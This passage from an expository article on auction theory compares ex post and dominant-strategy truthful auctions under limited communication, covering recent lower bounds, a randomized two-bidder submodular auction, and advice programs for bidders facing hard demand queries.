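Raising the price makes the second case worse, and lowering it makes the first worse. The proof has to show that a few queries aren't enough for the auctioneer to tell which case it is in.

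The gap may not persist in larger markets. Qiu and colleagues show that with many bidders of both types, even ordinary protocols can guarantee only about a third of the benchmark, so the limit of 36.6 percent no longer separates the two kinds of auction.

For the standard classes, the best known deterministic truthful auctions have much worse approximation factors than ordinary protocols. With a million goods and ignoring constants, the auctions' factor is about 224 for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders, while ordinary protocols achieve 2 or better. For general valuations, it is about 50,000 for the auctions and 1,000 for ordinary protocols. Nobody has proved that gaps this large are necessary. Randomized auctions do much better, with a factor of order log log m for XOS bidders in Rubinstein and Singla.

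### Honesty against any behavior

All these results use the ex post notion of truthfulness, which assumes that each of the other bidders answers according to some fixed valuation. Dominant-strategy truthfulness requires honesty to be the best choice even if the others answer spitefully or nonsensically. Suppose Ben claims a huge value for everything if Ana first says she likes the lens, and zero value for everything if she says she doesn't. Ana is then better off lying, although no fixed valuation would lead Ben to answer this way.

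In October 2026, Qiu proved that ruling out such cases is very costly. The main theorems cover deterministic auctions in which honest bidders never lose money and the auctioneer never pays bidders. With at most 2^γ bits of communication, where γ is between log m and m, the approximation factor is

- at least of order (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross substitutes,
- at least of order (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations, and
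- exactly of order m/γ for general valuations, which Qiu and Weinberg's auction achieves.

Polynomial communication corresponds to γ of order log m. The table compares the three standards for that case.

| Valuations | Ordinary protocols | Best known deterministic, ex post truthful | Limit for deterministic, dominant-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | order (m/log m)^(1/7) |
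| XOS | 1.58 | order √(m/log m) | order (m/log m)^(1/5) |
| general | order √m | order m/log m | order m/log m |

The first row is the most surprising. Under gross substitutes, VCG payments with polynomial communication give full efficiency and an ex post equilibrium, but no deterministic dominant-strategy auction with polynomial communication can guarantee any fixed share of the benchmark. The bound grows slowly with the number of goods, though. At a million goods, the formula gives only about 4.7, ignoring constants.

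To protect Ana from threats like Ben's, the auction must either guarantee her a good result however he reacts or make him commit before he learns her answer. Both options restrict how later questions can build on earlier answers. Qiu uses this restriction to turn a good dominant-strategy auction into a good one-round protocol, then shows that the one-round problem is too hard.

Four more theorems concern two bidders. Two of them assume matroid rank valuations, which are submodular valuations where each good adds either 0 or 1 to a bundle's value. A one-round protocol with polynomial communication can then secure about 77.1 percent of the benchmark, but securing any fixed share above 15/16 takes exponential communication. If goods can have different weights, even a randomized dominant-strategy auction needs exponential communication to secure 99.99 percent.

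The last theorem, however, gives a randomized dominant-strategy auction for two submodular bidders that secures about 61.8 percent of the optimal welfare with polynomial communication. No truthful auction with polynomial communication was previously known to beat 50 percent. The auction gives away some of the goods at random. It then asks both bidders how much each remaining good would add to their value, and the higher bidder gets the right to buy that good at the lower bidder's figure.

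### The effort of an honest answer

Bidders can answer truthfully only if they can work out the answer. For submodular valuations, finding the best bundle at given prices can be NP-hard. The proof that a posted-price auction is truthful therefore relies on bidders solving an intractable problem, and it no longer applies if they buy a different bundle.

Cai, Thomas and Weinberg (2020), in *Implementation in Advised Strategies*, weaken the requirement that bidders answer queries perfectly. The auctioneer supplies an advice program that takes a bidder's valuation and the bundle the bidder plans to buy. If the program finds a bundle with a larger surplus, it recommends that one. A bidder counts as following the advice if it never buys a bundle that the program could improve on, so it may use a better method of its own.

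The program has to be fast, but guaranteeing even a small fraction of the largest surplus is NP-hard. Cai and colleagues instead guarantee at least half of the largest surplus that would be possible if all prices doubled. In the earlier radio mast example, with prices of $11, $11 and $3, the largest surplus is $18. At doubled prices it would be $14, from the middle mast alone, so the program must find a bundle with a surplus of at least $7 at the actual prices.

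If all submodular bidders follow this advice, the posted-price auction loses at most a further constant factor, so its approximation factor is still of order (log log m)³. For subadditive bidders, the fast program's guarantee is much weaker and gets worse as the number of goods grows. The advice also assumes that the bidder, or its software, can already value any bundle. A company that needs a week of modeling to value each bundle would still have most of the work to do.

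There is little evidence on which type of query people find easier, and it is mixed. Soumalias and colleagues consider demand queries easier than value queries about random bundles, citing Cramton's experience with real auctions. Brero and colleagues conclude the opposite from the laboratory bidders who kept to a few bundles, and estimate the resulting efficiency losses at 4 to 11 percent. Neither paper reports an experiment that recorded the time and errors of the same people answering both types of query.

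Value queries are difficult partly because they require an exact number. Brero and colleagues report that a later version of MLCA, by Beyeler and colleagues, instead accepts an upper and a lower bound for each value. In simulations, its efficiency was comparable to the original's.
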